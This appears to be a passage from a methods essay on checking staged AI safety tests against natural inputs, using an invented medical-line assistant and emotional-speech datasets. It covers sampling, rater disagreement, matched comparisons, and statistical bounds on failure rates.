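In the invented example of the medical line, 500 of every 100,000 callers were panicking. A random sample of 1,000 calls would contain about five of them. An assistant that fails with 30% of panicking callers would handle all five correctly about one time in six (0.7⁵ = 0.17), in which case the developer would see no failures. The developer would need to sample about 20,000 calls to find 100 panicking callers.

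Researchers sometimes drop a category when they have too few examples. *Curriculum Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition from Crowdsourced Labels* (2018) used an early release of MSP-Podcast with so few clips of frightened speech that it counted fear as "other". That is reasonable in a study of training methods, but in a safety test it could leave the most dangerous failure untested. The developer should probably choose categories by how much harm a mistake would do, then keep collecting calls until each category has enough.

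### People change when someone records them

The linguist William Labov described the "observer's paradox" that researchers must observe people to find out how they talk when nobody is observing them. Secret recording would avoid this, but Batliner and colleagues call it probably unethical and say that the law generally prohibits it. The WHiSER collection uses recordings from President Nixon's Oval Office, where most visitors didn't know about the microphones. Those tapes were already historical records, so a developer can't copy the method.

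A more acceptable approach is to tell people they are being recorded but say little about why. In Switchboard, a collection of American phone conversations, paid volunteers talked about set topics such as recycling. They knew they were being recorded, but the researchers explained the purpose only in general terms, according to *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?* For *Switchboard-Affect*, Romana, Narain and colleagues (2025) had raters label the emotion in 10,000 segments of these recordings. Because the conversations were recorded decades before that study, the speakers can't have been performing for it, but they also had no chance to refuse to take part.

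Researchers can also ask for recordings that people have already made. For *Emotional Voice Messages (EMOVOME) database* (2024), Gómez-Zaragozá, del Amor and colleagues paid 100 people 25 euros each to donate WhatsApp voice messages they had sent before hearing of the study. This avoids the observer's paradox almost completely, since the speakers were talking to friends or other contacts rather than to researchers.

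The drawback is that donors choose what to give. Each person had to upload four positive, four neutral and four negative messages, so the collection can't show how common each kind is. People probably also kept back their most private messages. The researchers then rejected 574 of the 1,605 donated recordings for background noise.

The developer of the medical line could likewise ask callers for permission after the call, when the request can no longer affect how they speak. This suggestion is inferred from the speech research. Its weakness is that the worst calls could be missing, because a man whose wife died after the call is less likely to agree than someone who rang about a rash. The developer should at least count refusals and, if the law allows, check whether those calls were longer or more often ended with a nurse.

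Consent also needs to cover how a recording will be used. A podcaster who publishes under an open licence has agreed to copying, but a guest may not expect strangers to label her sadness. Busso and colleagues replace speakers' names with numbers, and Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues release the sound files only to people who sign an agreement. Neither measure prevents someone who knows a speaker from recognising the voice. Callers to a medical line also name other people, who haven't given consent.

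### People who speak for an audience

Romana and colleagues don't consider podcasts fully spontaneous, because podcasters often have a message or story to convey and may change how they speak to be more engaging. Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues add that people on television and in online videos are generally experts at communicating, so they may not represent everyone else.

Some evidence suggests that the audience affects how people express emotion. All the recognizers that Romana and colleagues tested were better at detecting sadness and happiness in the phone conversations than in podcasts, but worse at detecting anger. The researchers suspect that people show anger more openly on podcasts than to a stranger on the phone. But different people labelled the two collections, so differences in labelling could also explain the results.

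People can also change what they type in a chat when they know that others might read it. WildChat's users knew this, so some may have left out private worries, and others may have tried to provoke the model for fun. Conversations from the product itself are therefore probably better for a safety test than those from a public demonstration, although no safety study has isolated the effect of an audience.

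### Searching for emotion with a recognizer

Because emotion is rare, MSP-Podcast used software to look for it. The project divided the podcasts into millions of short turns and discarded those with music, noise or several speakers. Emotion recognizers then ranked the remaining turns, for example from most to least angry. A trained listener checked the turns near the top of each list, and raters labelled the ones that passed.

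Using a recognizer to select turns for people to label brings its mistakes into the collection, because nobody hears the emotional turns that it ranks low. Many of the recognizers were trained on acted speech, so they may have given higher ranks to podcasters who sounded like actors.

Suppose 100 frightened people call the medical line, 40 of them loud and 60 quiet. A recognizer finds 36 of the loud callers and six of the quiet ones, and the developer builds a test from these 42 calls. An assistant that helps every loud caller and no quiet ones fails on 14% of the test calls (6 of 42) but on 60% of the original 100. Having people check the 42 recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because all 42 callers really are frightened.

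Busso and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by using more than 48 selection criteria, based on different models, training data and kinds of input. They also built a test set, Test 2, by labelling every suitable turn from 117 podcasts, without using recognizers to select turns. Their counts can be used to compare Test 2 with the rest of the collection.

| Label | Rest of the collection (253,083 turns) | Test 2, no recognizers (14,822 turns) |
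|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.6% | 45.8% |
| Happiness | 22.1% | 18.9% |
| Anger | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Sadness | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| Fear | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Raters didn't agree | 17.9% | 19.4% |

Anger is about four times as common in the part that recognizers helped to choose, but fear is no more common there. Podcasts may contain very little fear, or the recognizers may be bad at finding it. The 117 podcasts could also differ from the others by chance. Whatever the reason, the search produced few examples of fear, the emotion that matters most on the medical line.

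Test 2 isn't a random sample of speech either. The researchers found most of their podcasts by searching for topics likely to be emotional, and they excluded turns shorter than 2.75 seconds or with fewer than five words. These limits would have removed most of the turns in the eye patients' calls that Michael and colleagues studied. The listeners also rejected turns with swearing, which is odd because angry people often swear.

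Romana and colleagues instead used a recognizer to score each segment as low, medium or high for how positive, energetic and dominant the speaker sounded, then sampled evenly from all 27 combinations. Their raters therefore also heard segments with unremarkable scores. A frightened speaker whom the recognizer scored wrongly could still enter the collection, although the final mix depended on its scores.

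The corresponding selection rule for a safety test would be to combine a targeted search with a random sample and record why each item was included. Williams and colleagues tested part of this in a safety study, where they forecast the larger changes in ChatGPT's misbehaviour better from a random sample of conversations than from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. The advice to search with several detectors instead of one is still an inference from the speech research.

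### Labels without a script

A natural recording, unlike an acted one, has no intended emotion to use as its label. Researchers usually ask several people what emotion they hear, so the label describes the listeners' impressions, which may differ from what the speaker felt.

Some researchers also ask speakers to report their own emotions. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) describes MuSE, a collection of recordings of 28 students during and after their final exams, with both the students' own reports and labels from online workers. But speakers' reports can be hard to interpret too. Many of the children in FAU Aibo were clearly bored by the end, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they all said it had been fun.

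Raters may be unreliable. In 2021, Busso and colleagues noticed that online workers were taking new tasks the moment they appeared, which suggested bots, and that some had labelled every clip in a batch "happy". They removed 430 workers and 44,968 of their answers. They then hired students, who had to pass a test and received weekly feedback. The students' labels were more consistent, but 75 people at one university supplied about two thirds of all the answers.

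### What a majority label discards

Even careful raters disagree. In the invented example below, five raters listen to four calls to the medical line. A call gets a label if at least three raters choose that label.

| Call | Votes | Majority label | Share who heard fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 fear | Fear | 100% |
| 2 | 3 fear, 2 neutral | Fear | 60% |
| 3 | 2 fear, 3 neutral | Neutral | 40% |
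| 4 | 2 fear, 2 sadness, 1 neutral | None | 40% |

Calls 2 and 3 get opposite labels even though they differ by only one vote. Calls 1 and 2 get the same label despite the raters' doubts about call 2. An assistant's decision to transfer caller 3 to a nurse counts as a mistake in the test, although two of the five raters would probably approve. Many researchers would drop call 4 because it has no majority, but four of the five raters heard distress and disagreed only about which kind.

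In FAU Aibo, 619 words had a majority vote for "touchy", "reprimanding" or "angry". When the researchers merged the three labels into one category, 1,557 words had a majority for it, because votes that had been split between the labels now counted together.

Researchers lose many recordings by requiring annotators to agree. About 10% of the words in FAU Aibo had no majority label, and Romana and colleagues found no consensus for a third of their segments. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) used only the MSP-Podcast clips with one of eight emotion labels, which leaves out those the collection calls "mixed". The remaining clips are easier for people to judge, and probably for software too.

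It is better to keep every rater's answer. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) converted the votes for each clip into a probability for each emotion, which was possible because the MSP-Podcast dataset includes the individual votes. A safety team could do the same with its judges' verdicts. This may make safety tests more predictive, but this is only an inference.

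Raters may also disagree because the speaker has more than one emotion. MSP-Podcast's raters chose one main emotion, then chose every other emotion they heard from a longer list. Among the emotions only on the longer list, they most often chose concern, amusement and frustration. Concern may describe many callers to a medical line better than fear does, but a test with only the usual categories would record those callers as afraid or neutral.

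Batliner and colleagues find very high agreement between raters suspicious in natural speech, where many cases are unclear. It may mean that someone removed the difficult recordings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement in MSP-Podcast was 0.51 on a test set with equal numbers of each emotion and 0.29 on Test 2.

Raters may also agree on some labels but not others. In EMOVOME, they mostly agreed on whether a message was positive or negative (0.61 to 0.75 between pairs of raters), but much less on how strongly the speaker felt (0.08 to 0.41). If nurses judging medical calls have the same difficulty, they may agree that a caller is unhappy but disagree about whether the call is urgent.

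### How much the raters hear

A label also depends on how much speech it covers. Someone can be calm for most of a long turn and frightened at the end, so a single label for the whole turn may hide the fear. But a single word may be too short to judge. MSP-Podcast's turns last between 2.75 and 11 seconds for these two reasons.

In FAU Aibo, the students labelled single words, and the researchers later combined these into short phrases. The researchers were looking for departures from neutral speech, so they didn't label phrases by simple majority. If a phrase had three neutral words and two in the tone of a parent talking to a baby, they labelled the phrase with that tone. A developer looking for signs of an emergency has an even better reason not to go by the majority when one sentence sounds frightened and several sound calm.

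Labels also depend on how much context the labellers have. The students who labelled the FAU Aibo recordings first listened to each child's whole session, so that they could tell a child who always sounded bored from one who had become bored. But they heard only the child's voice, so they didn't know what the robot dog was doing. In Romana and colleagues' study, raters heard isolated segments in random order, and some labelled speakers as emotional when they were only describing a past emotional event.

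The judges of a medical call should therefore probably hear everything up to the moment the assistant has to act. They shouldn't hear the rest, because a judge who knows the wife was having a heart attack will find the warning signs obvious.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

An emotion label doesn't show whether the system failed. In SympaFly, a separate labeller judged how successful each call was. Callers repeated themselves about as often in successful calls as in unsuccessful ones, although repetition looks like a sign of trouble. The researchers suggest that cooperative callers repeat and rephrase until the system understands them. Calls could recover after as many as five failed steps in a row.

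Counting every call with an upset or repetitive caller as a failure would mislabel many calls that went well. It would also miss the man who needed a nurse but politely accepted an appointment on Thursday. A more direct definition of a failure is a call that the assistant kept but a nurse should have taken. Several nurses could judge whether a nurse should have taken each call, without knowing what the assistant did, and the developer could store each nurse's answer.

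The developer could then report two failure rates, one for calls that every nurse would have taken and one for calls on which they disagreed. Suppose version A of the assistant misses 2 of 50 clear emergencies and 30 of 50 disputed calls, while version B misses 10 clear emergencies and 15 disputed calls. A single combined rate would favour B, which misses 25 calls in total while A misses 32, even though B misses five times as many of the emergencies that every nurse recognised.

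## How can a staged test be checked against natural inputs?

The developer of the medical line can judge the assistant on real calls by comparing its answers with the nurses' verdicts. Recordings of real callers will always be scarce, so most testing will still use actors and synthesizers. Even a small set of natural recordings can show how much the results of those staged tests differ from results on real calls.

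### Making matched versions

Comparing a caller's recording with a reading and a synthesized copy is a good start. Adding a transcript and an actor's re-enactment, like those in the radio study, separates more of the causes. The developer cuts off each recording at the point where the assistant has to decide, then makes these four versions with the same words.

| Version | Compare it with | What a difference suggests |
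|---|---|---|
| Actor's re-enactment | The original | Felt fear affects the assistant differently from acted fear |
| Synthesized frightened voice | The actor | The assistant reacts differently to a human voice |
| Plain reading by a person | The actor and the original | The assistant responds to emotion in the voice |
| Transcript | The plain reading | The assistant mishears words |

Every spoken version should go through the same phone line, and the same model should answer all of them. The set should also include calls that a nurse shouldn't take, because otherwise an assistant that transferred everyone would get a perfect score.

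Using an actor weakens the comparison because the actor and the caller differ in more than emotion. In 1995, the research institute SRI avoided this problem by having the same people speak in every version. *Modeling Systematic Variations in Pronunciation via a Language-Dependent Hidden Speaking Mode* (Ostendorf, Byrne and colleagues) reports that a speech recognizer had an error rate of 52.6% on spontaneous phone conversations, 37.4% when the speakers acted out the same words as if in conversation, and 28.8% when they read them. Acting therefore reproduced only about a third of the difference in error rate between reading and real conversation. *Pronunciation variant analysis using speaking style parallel corpus* (Nakajima, Hirano and colleagues, 2001) also found that spontaneous Japanese speech was harder to recognize than readings of the same transcripts.

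Recognizers have improved so much that the sizes of these gaps are out of date, but the design is still good. The developer couldn't decently ask a man to re-enact his call about his wife's collapse, but people who called about a rash might agree to repeat theirs. The repeated calls would show how much of the effect of using an actor comes from the actor being a different person from the original caller.

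### Dividing the gap

Suppose the developer's usual test uses a synthesizer to speak a tester's lines in a frightened voice. The developer picks 200 real calls that every nurse would have taken, and the tester writes a new line for the situation in each call. The results below are invented.

| Version | Words | Voice | Calls wrongly kept from a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | Caller's | Caller's | 60 (30%) |
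| Actor's re-enactment | Caller's | Actor's, frightened | 44 (22%) |
| Synthesized copy | Caller's | Synthesizer's, frightened | 36 (18%) |
| Usual staged test | Tester's | Synthesizer's, frightened | 16 (8%) |
| Plain reading | Caller's | Reader's, neutral | 70 (35%) |
| Transcript | Caller's | None | 72 (36%) |

The usual test finds a failure rate of 8%, which is 22 percentage points below the 30% found with real calls. Felt emotion accounts for 8 points of this gap (30% against 22%), the human voice for 4 (22% against 18%) and the wording for 10 (18% against 8%). A perfect actor reading the usual script would still leave almost half of the gap, and the easiest improvement is to give the synthesizer real callers' words.

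Compared with a plain reading in a neutral voice, the actor's fear cut the failure rate by 13 points, but the callers' own fear cut it by only 5. The assistant does respond to a frightened voice, but mostly to the kind that actors produce, which can't be seen from the total gap alone. It does about equally badly with the transcript and the plain reading, so mishearing isn't the main problem.

The share of the difference assigned to each change can depend on the order of the changes. The voice may hardly matter if the tester's words make the emergency obvious, but it could matter a lot if a caller's words are vague. Tuncer and colleagues found that the effects of two such changes didn't simply add up in their Turkish recordings. With a standard synthesized voice, the error rate was 5.7 points lower than on the human recordings. It was 1.8 points lower when they added the recordings' sound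 quality, 0.5 points higher when they instead copied each speaker's voice, and 5.2 points higher when they did both. The developer could test for a similar effect by also having the actor speak the tester's lines.

### A matched check that overturned a finding

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of voice and wording by comparing two systems. Qwen2-Audio received a recording of a spoken passage, and a text model received a speech recognizer's transcript of it. The researchers asked both systems questions that the passage didn't answer, and counted how often each made up an answer when it could have said it didn't know.

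| Questions | Speech | Qwen2-Audio made up an answer | Transcript system made up an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Synthesized | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Written by people | Synthesized | 78.6% | 11.1% |
| Written by people | Read by people | 72.2% | 65.9% |

The transcript system did better than Qwen2-Audio on the model-written questions, but it lost nearly all of its advantage on human speech. It had done well on the model-written questions because the synthesized voice was easy to transcribe. Without the results for human speech, the gap could have been explained by a failure of reasoning in Qwen2-Audio, since the transcript system's success seemed to show that the recordings contained enough information.

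The staged test was misleading about both systems, for different reasons. Qwen2-Audio's rate rose by 61 points when the questions changed but didn't change reliably with the voice. The transcript system's rate rose by 55 points when the voice changed. A developer who had improved only the voice would still have thought Qwen2-Audio was far more reliable than it was.

The comparison of questions is less reliable than the comparison of voices, because the model-written set had only 40 unanswerable questions and used longer recordings. The human speech was also staged, since volunteers read paragraphs aloud. Spontaneous speech might have given a different result.

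### Comparing call by call

To claim that acting changes the assistant's behaviour, the developer should compare the two versions of each call, not just the totals. Suppose that 36 calls fail in both the original and the acted version, 24 fail only in the original, and 8 fail only in the acted version. McNemar's test uses the 32 calls that fail in only one version. If acting made no difference, each of these failures would be equally likely to occur in either version, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur about 0.7% of the time.

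The difference of 8 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13 points. If the developer had instead used 200 original recordings and acted versions of 200 other calls, the same percentages would give an interval from just below 0 to about 17 points. Pairing removes the differences between easy and difficult calls, so the test needs fewer recordings. In the experiment by Nesterenko and colleagues, the transcript system made up an answer to 72 questions only when the voice was human, and to three only when it was synthesized.

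Some disagreements come from chance, because neither the assistant nor a synthesizer gives the same output every time. When Tuncer and colleagues synthesized their closest copies twice, the two sets agreed only moderately on which sentences were hard to recognize (a correlation of 0.69). Results from human recordings can't be expected to match results from the copies much more closely than the two sets of copies match each other. The developer should therefore run the original recordings twice as well, to see how often the assistant's output changes when the input stays the same.

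### Rankings need many models

A claim that the staged test puts assistants in the right order needs a different statistic. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of n models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between an assistant's two ranks. Suppose five assistants rank in the same order on the staged and natural calls, except that two neighbours swap places. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, which looks excellent.

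But there are 120 ways to rank five assistants. One matches the natural order exactly and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a random ranking has a 5 in 120 chance of a correlation of 0.9 or higher. Counting equally strong negative correlations doubles that to 10 in 120, a two-sided p of about 0.08. With four assistants, even a perfect match gives the same p.

Comparing more models makes the estimated correlation more precise, but only slowly. Even with the 17 speech models that Sun and colleagues compared, the correlation of 0.81 for Japanese had a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.93, and the correlation of 0.35 for English with Google's voices had an interval of −0.15 to 0.79.

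The result also depends on how different the models are. When Tuncer and colleagues added 13 recognizers to the six that had kept their order on the Chatterbox copies, roughly 3% to 5% of the pairs changed order. Ranking a very good model above a very bad one is easy, but a developer usually has to choose between two similar ones. With only two or three assistants, it is better to drop the correlation and check whether the difference between any two of them is about the same on the original recordings as on the staged ones.

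A staged test can also favour a system that learned from similar staged material. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports results for two speech recognizers, one trained on real children's speech and the other on synthesized children's speech. On one collection of real recordings, the recognizer trained on real speech had an error rate of 14.6%, compared with 20.6% for the other. On synthesized test speech, the recognizer trained on synthesized speech did better, with an error rate of 3.2% compared with 3.8%.

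### Checking and correcting a rate

If the claim is about how often the assistant will fail, the natural statistic is calibration error, as in the customer-service tests. Two overall averages can match even when the rates for each kind of call differ. For rare failures, a ratio is more useful than a difference in percentage points, so Williams and colleagues report how many times too high or too low their forecasts were.

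Developers can correct a staged test's error if it is consistent. Suppose three earlier versions of the assistant failed 8%, 10% and 12% of the staged calls, and 24%, 31% and 35% of the natural ones. Multiplying the staged rate by three looks reasonable, since each natural rate is about three times the staged one. To check this method, the developer can leave out each version in turn and predict its natural rate from the other two. The average error in this example is about one percentage point. Tuncer and colleagues used a similar check and decided in advance to accept an average error of up to three points. The correction may stop working with a new version that uses the voice differently.

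A developer can also combine natural and staged inputs. Suppose a developer has callers' permission to use the transcripts of 5,000 calls, but the voice recordings of only 200 of them. The developer synthesizes audio for all 5,000 calls, and the assistant fails on 17% of them. For the 200 calls with both versions, the assistant fails on 30% of the original recordings and 18% of the synthesized ones. Adding this 12-point difference to the 17% gives a corrected estimate of 29%.

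Whether the copies improve the estimate depends on how often each copy gives the same result as its original. If 26 calls fail only in the original and two only in the copy, the 95% interval is about 29% ± 5, compared with 30% ± 6.4 from the 200 recordings alone. That is as precise as an estimate from about 320 recordings. If the split is 34 to 10, the two failure rates still differ by 12 points, but the copies don't narrow the interval.

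*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) tested methods for combining synthetic data with human labels on text tasks such as judging politeness. Estimates from synthetic data alone were largely biased. Combining the two increased the effective sample size by more than 50% in the best cases.

### What a clean result can show

A test that finds no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent inputs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so finding none in 300 puts the 95% upper bound near 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of inputs approximates this bound. Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

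| Failure rate to rule out | Independent inputs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Kaur (2026) reviewed eight published test sets in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The largest had 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

The inputs have to be independent, and staged inputs often aren't. Suppose the 300 inputs are ten versions each of 30 calls. A standard correction divides the number of inputs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per call and ρ here is the correlation between results within a call. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 inputs are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. For the same reason, five matched versions each of 200 calls don't count as 1,000 independent calls.

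Repeated runs can cause similar confusion. Kaur cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 with 328 harmful prompts, four of which produced a response judged worse than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only how many prompts produced a bad one, so readers can't estimate how often a user would get a bad response.

An upper bound on the failure rate is also only as reliable as the search for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for a side effect before accepting that there was none. If the software that checks the assistant's decisions misses half of the failures, finding none in 300 trials rules out only rates above 2%, instead of rates above 1%.

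Even with a perfect checker, the bound applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. An assistant might help every loud caller and no quiet ones, and a test with 30,000 loud actors would not reveal that failure. Kaur points out that a clean result on test inputs puts no upper limit on failures in use unless something links the test inputs to those in use. The matched recordings provide evidence for that link.

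Kaur also recommends a positive control, a model already known to have the fault. The medical line could use an old version that often failed real callers. Suppose the staged test catches such versions 90% of the time and wrongly fails acceptable ones 10% of the time. An acceptable version is then nine times as likely to pass as a faulty one. If the test wrongly fails acceptable versions 85% of the time, they are only 1.5 times as likely to pass. Interpreting a pass therefore requires knowing how often the red team's test fails acceptable models, as well as how often it catches bad ones.

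The developer may also want to know whether more testing would uncover new kinds of failure. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next call reveals a new kind from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 3,000 replayed calls contain six such kinds, the chance is about 6 in 3,000. Ordinary upper bounds on that chance can be too low if developers keep checking the results and stop when they like them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that stays valid whenever the developer stops. The paper extends it to test inputs with a different mix from real use, provided the difference is known. That would exclude most invented prompts, since nobody knows how often users would send them.

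### Oversampling rare calls

Replaying extra risky calls and reweighting the results also works with more than two groups, and the developer can choose how many calls to replay from each. For example, software could sort 100,000 past calls into three groups, and the developer could replay 500 from each.

| Group | Share of all calls | Failures in 500 replayed calls | Expected failures per 100,000 calls |
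|---|---|---|---|
| Caller seems distressed | 0.5% | 100 (20%) | 100 |
| Caller mentions a possibly serious symptom | 9.5% | 10 (2%) | 190 |
| All other calls | 90% | 1 (0.2%) | 180 |

The assistant failed 111 of the 1,500 replayed calls, or 7.4%. Weighting each group by its prevalence gives 470 failures per 100,000 calls, or 0.47%. Without the weights, the estimate would be about 16 times too high.

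The estimate for the other calls again depends on a single failure, and its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 1,000 failures per 100,000 calls. With 1,500 replays, the developer would estimate the overall rate most precisely by using about 1,090 on these ordinary calls, 360 on possibly serious symptoms and 50 on distressed callers. But 50 distressed callers would be too few to compare two assistants, so the best sample depends on whether the overall rate or the comparison matters more.

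The software will sometimes put a quiet, frightened caller in the wrong group. This makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the developer still knows that caller's chance of selection. Prompts that a tester invented have no such chance, so weighting them can't produce an estimate of real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the same principle to a model's replies, and warns that the estimate's precision depends heavily on how the tester skews the sample.

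### When there are no natural recordings

Before launch, there are no recordings of real callers using the assistant, and it shouldn't handle real emergencies untested just to produce them. Suitable recordings may already exist, because emergency services often record their calls. Researchers who trained an emotion recognizer on French emergency calls got access to some. Callers may talk differently to a nurse than to a machine, but the fear and words in these recordings are natural.

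If the developer can't get those recordings, it can measure the gap on the most similar natural calls available, perhaps from parents worried about a fever. If staged versions of those calls reveal only a third of the failures, it would be rash to assume that staged terror reveals a larger share. The correction for terrified calls might also be a different size, since Juslin and colleagues found that the acoustic differences between acted and spontaneous speech changed with emotional intensity.

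Engineers add a safety margin to allow for this kind of uncertainty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests doing the same with benchmarks and treating their failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in real use. The developer might require the assistant to fail in at most 1% of staged emergencies if 5% would be tolerable in real ones. The developer should state that the factor of five is a judgement.

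Using several actors and synthesizers also helps, especially if some of them play callers who are trying to stay calm. A failure with any of them is a reason to fix the assistant, but even if it passes with all of them, the staged voices may share the same flaw. The safest next step is a limited launch in which a nurse listens to every call and can take over. These calls also provide the first natural recordings.

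### Why benchmark builders rarely run this check

People who build public safety tests usually have no natural inputs from the systems they want to test, and they may never learn whether their tests predicted anything. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark builders, who often didn't know who was using their work. One had published his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any developer had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it, but without feedback he had little reason to.

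The five benchmark builders knew that real use changes. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy, which an older test would miss. Yet only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. Another, who worked on mental health, said the new data he would need for an update was hard to get. A test has a clear outcome to predict only if experts agree well enough on what counts as harm, and his experts had needed several training sessions and rounds of labelling to reach that agreement.

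They were more worried about leaks, because models may train on published test questions and then pass without being any safer. One builder gave each dataset an estimated expiry date for this reason. Natural recordings would have the same problem once public, so the developer of the medical line should keep some calls private and replace them regularly.

Li and colleagues recruited mostly through their own contacts, so five other builders might describe different obstacles. The researchers recommend that companies publish outlines of their internal safety tests, and that a body such as the US standards agency NIST pass feedback to benchmark builders. A company could go further, without releasing any conversations, by running an outside benchmark on several of its past models and publishing the scores next to each model's failure rate in use. Testing predictive validity requires this comparison.

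### What a test report should disclose

To judge a staged result, readers need to know where the inputs came from. Tuncer and colleagues ask that reports name the synthesizer and the voices and include a comparison with real recordings. Kaur asks for exact counts and the unit of analysis. The table applies their advice to the developer's usual staged test.

| What to disclose | Example for the medical line |
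|---|---|
| Who wrote and spoke the inputs | A tester wrote them; a named synthesizer spoke them in a frightened voice |
| How each item got into the test | Based on 200 real calls that every nurse would have taken |
| Independent inputs and runs | 200 calls, one run each |
| Failures and uncertainty | 16 failures, or 8% (95% interval 5% to 13%) |
| Result on matched natural inputs | 60 failures on the original recordings |
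| Failures found only in the staged version | 5 of the 16 |
| Known gaps | Callers who refused permission; anything after the assistant's first decision |

Few published results include this much. Kaur checked nine public documents about leading AI models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 34% stated which risks they left out.

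That review also recommends calling a test result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability. The developer can accurately report that the assistant failed 8% of the staged emergencies, but it would be wrong to say that it will fail 8% of real ones, because it failed 30% of the original recordings.
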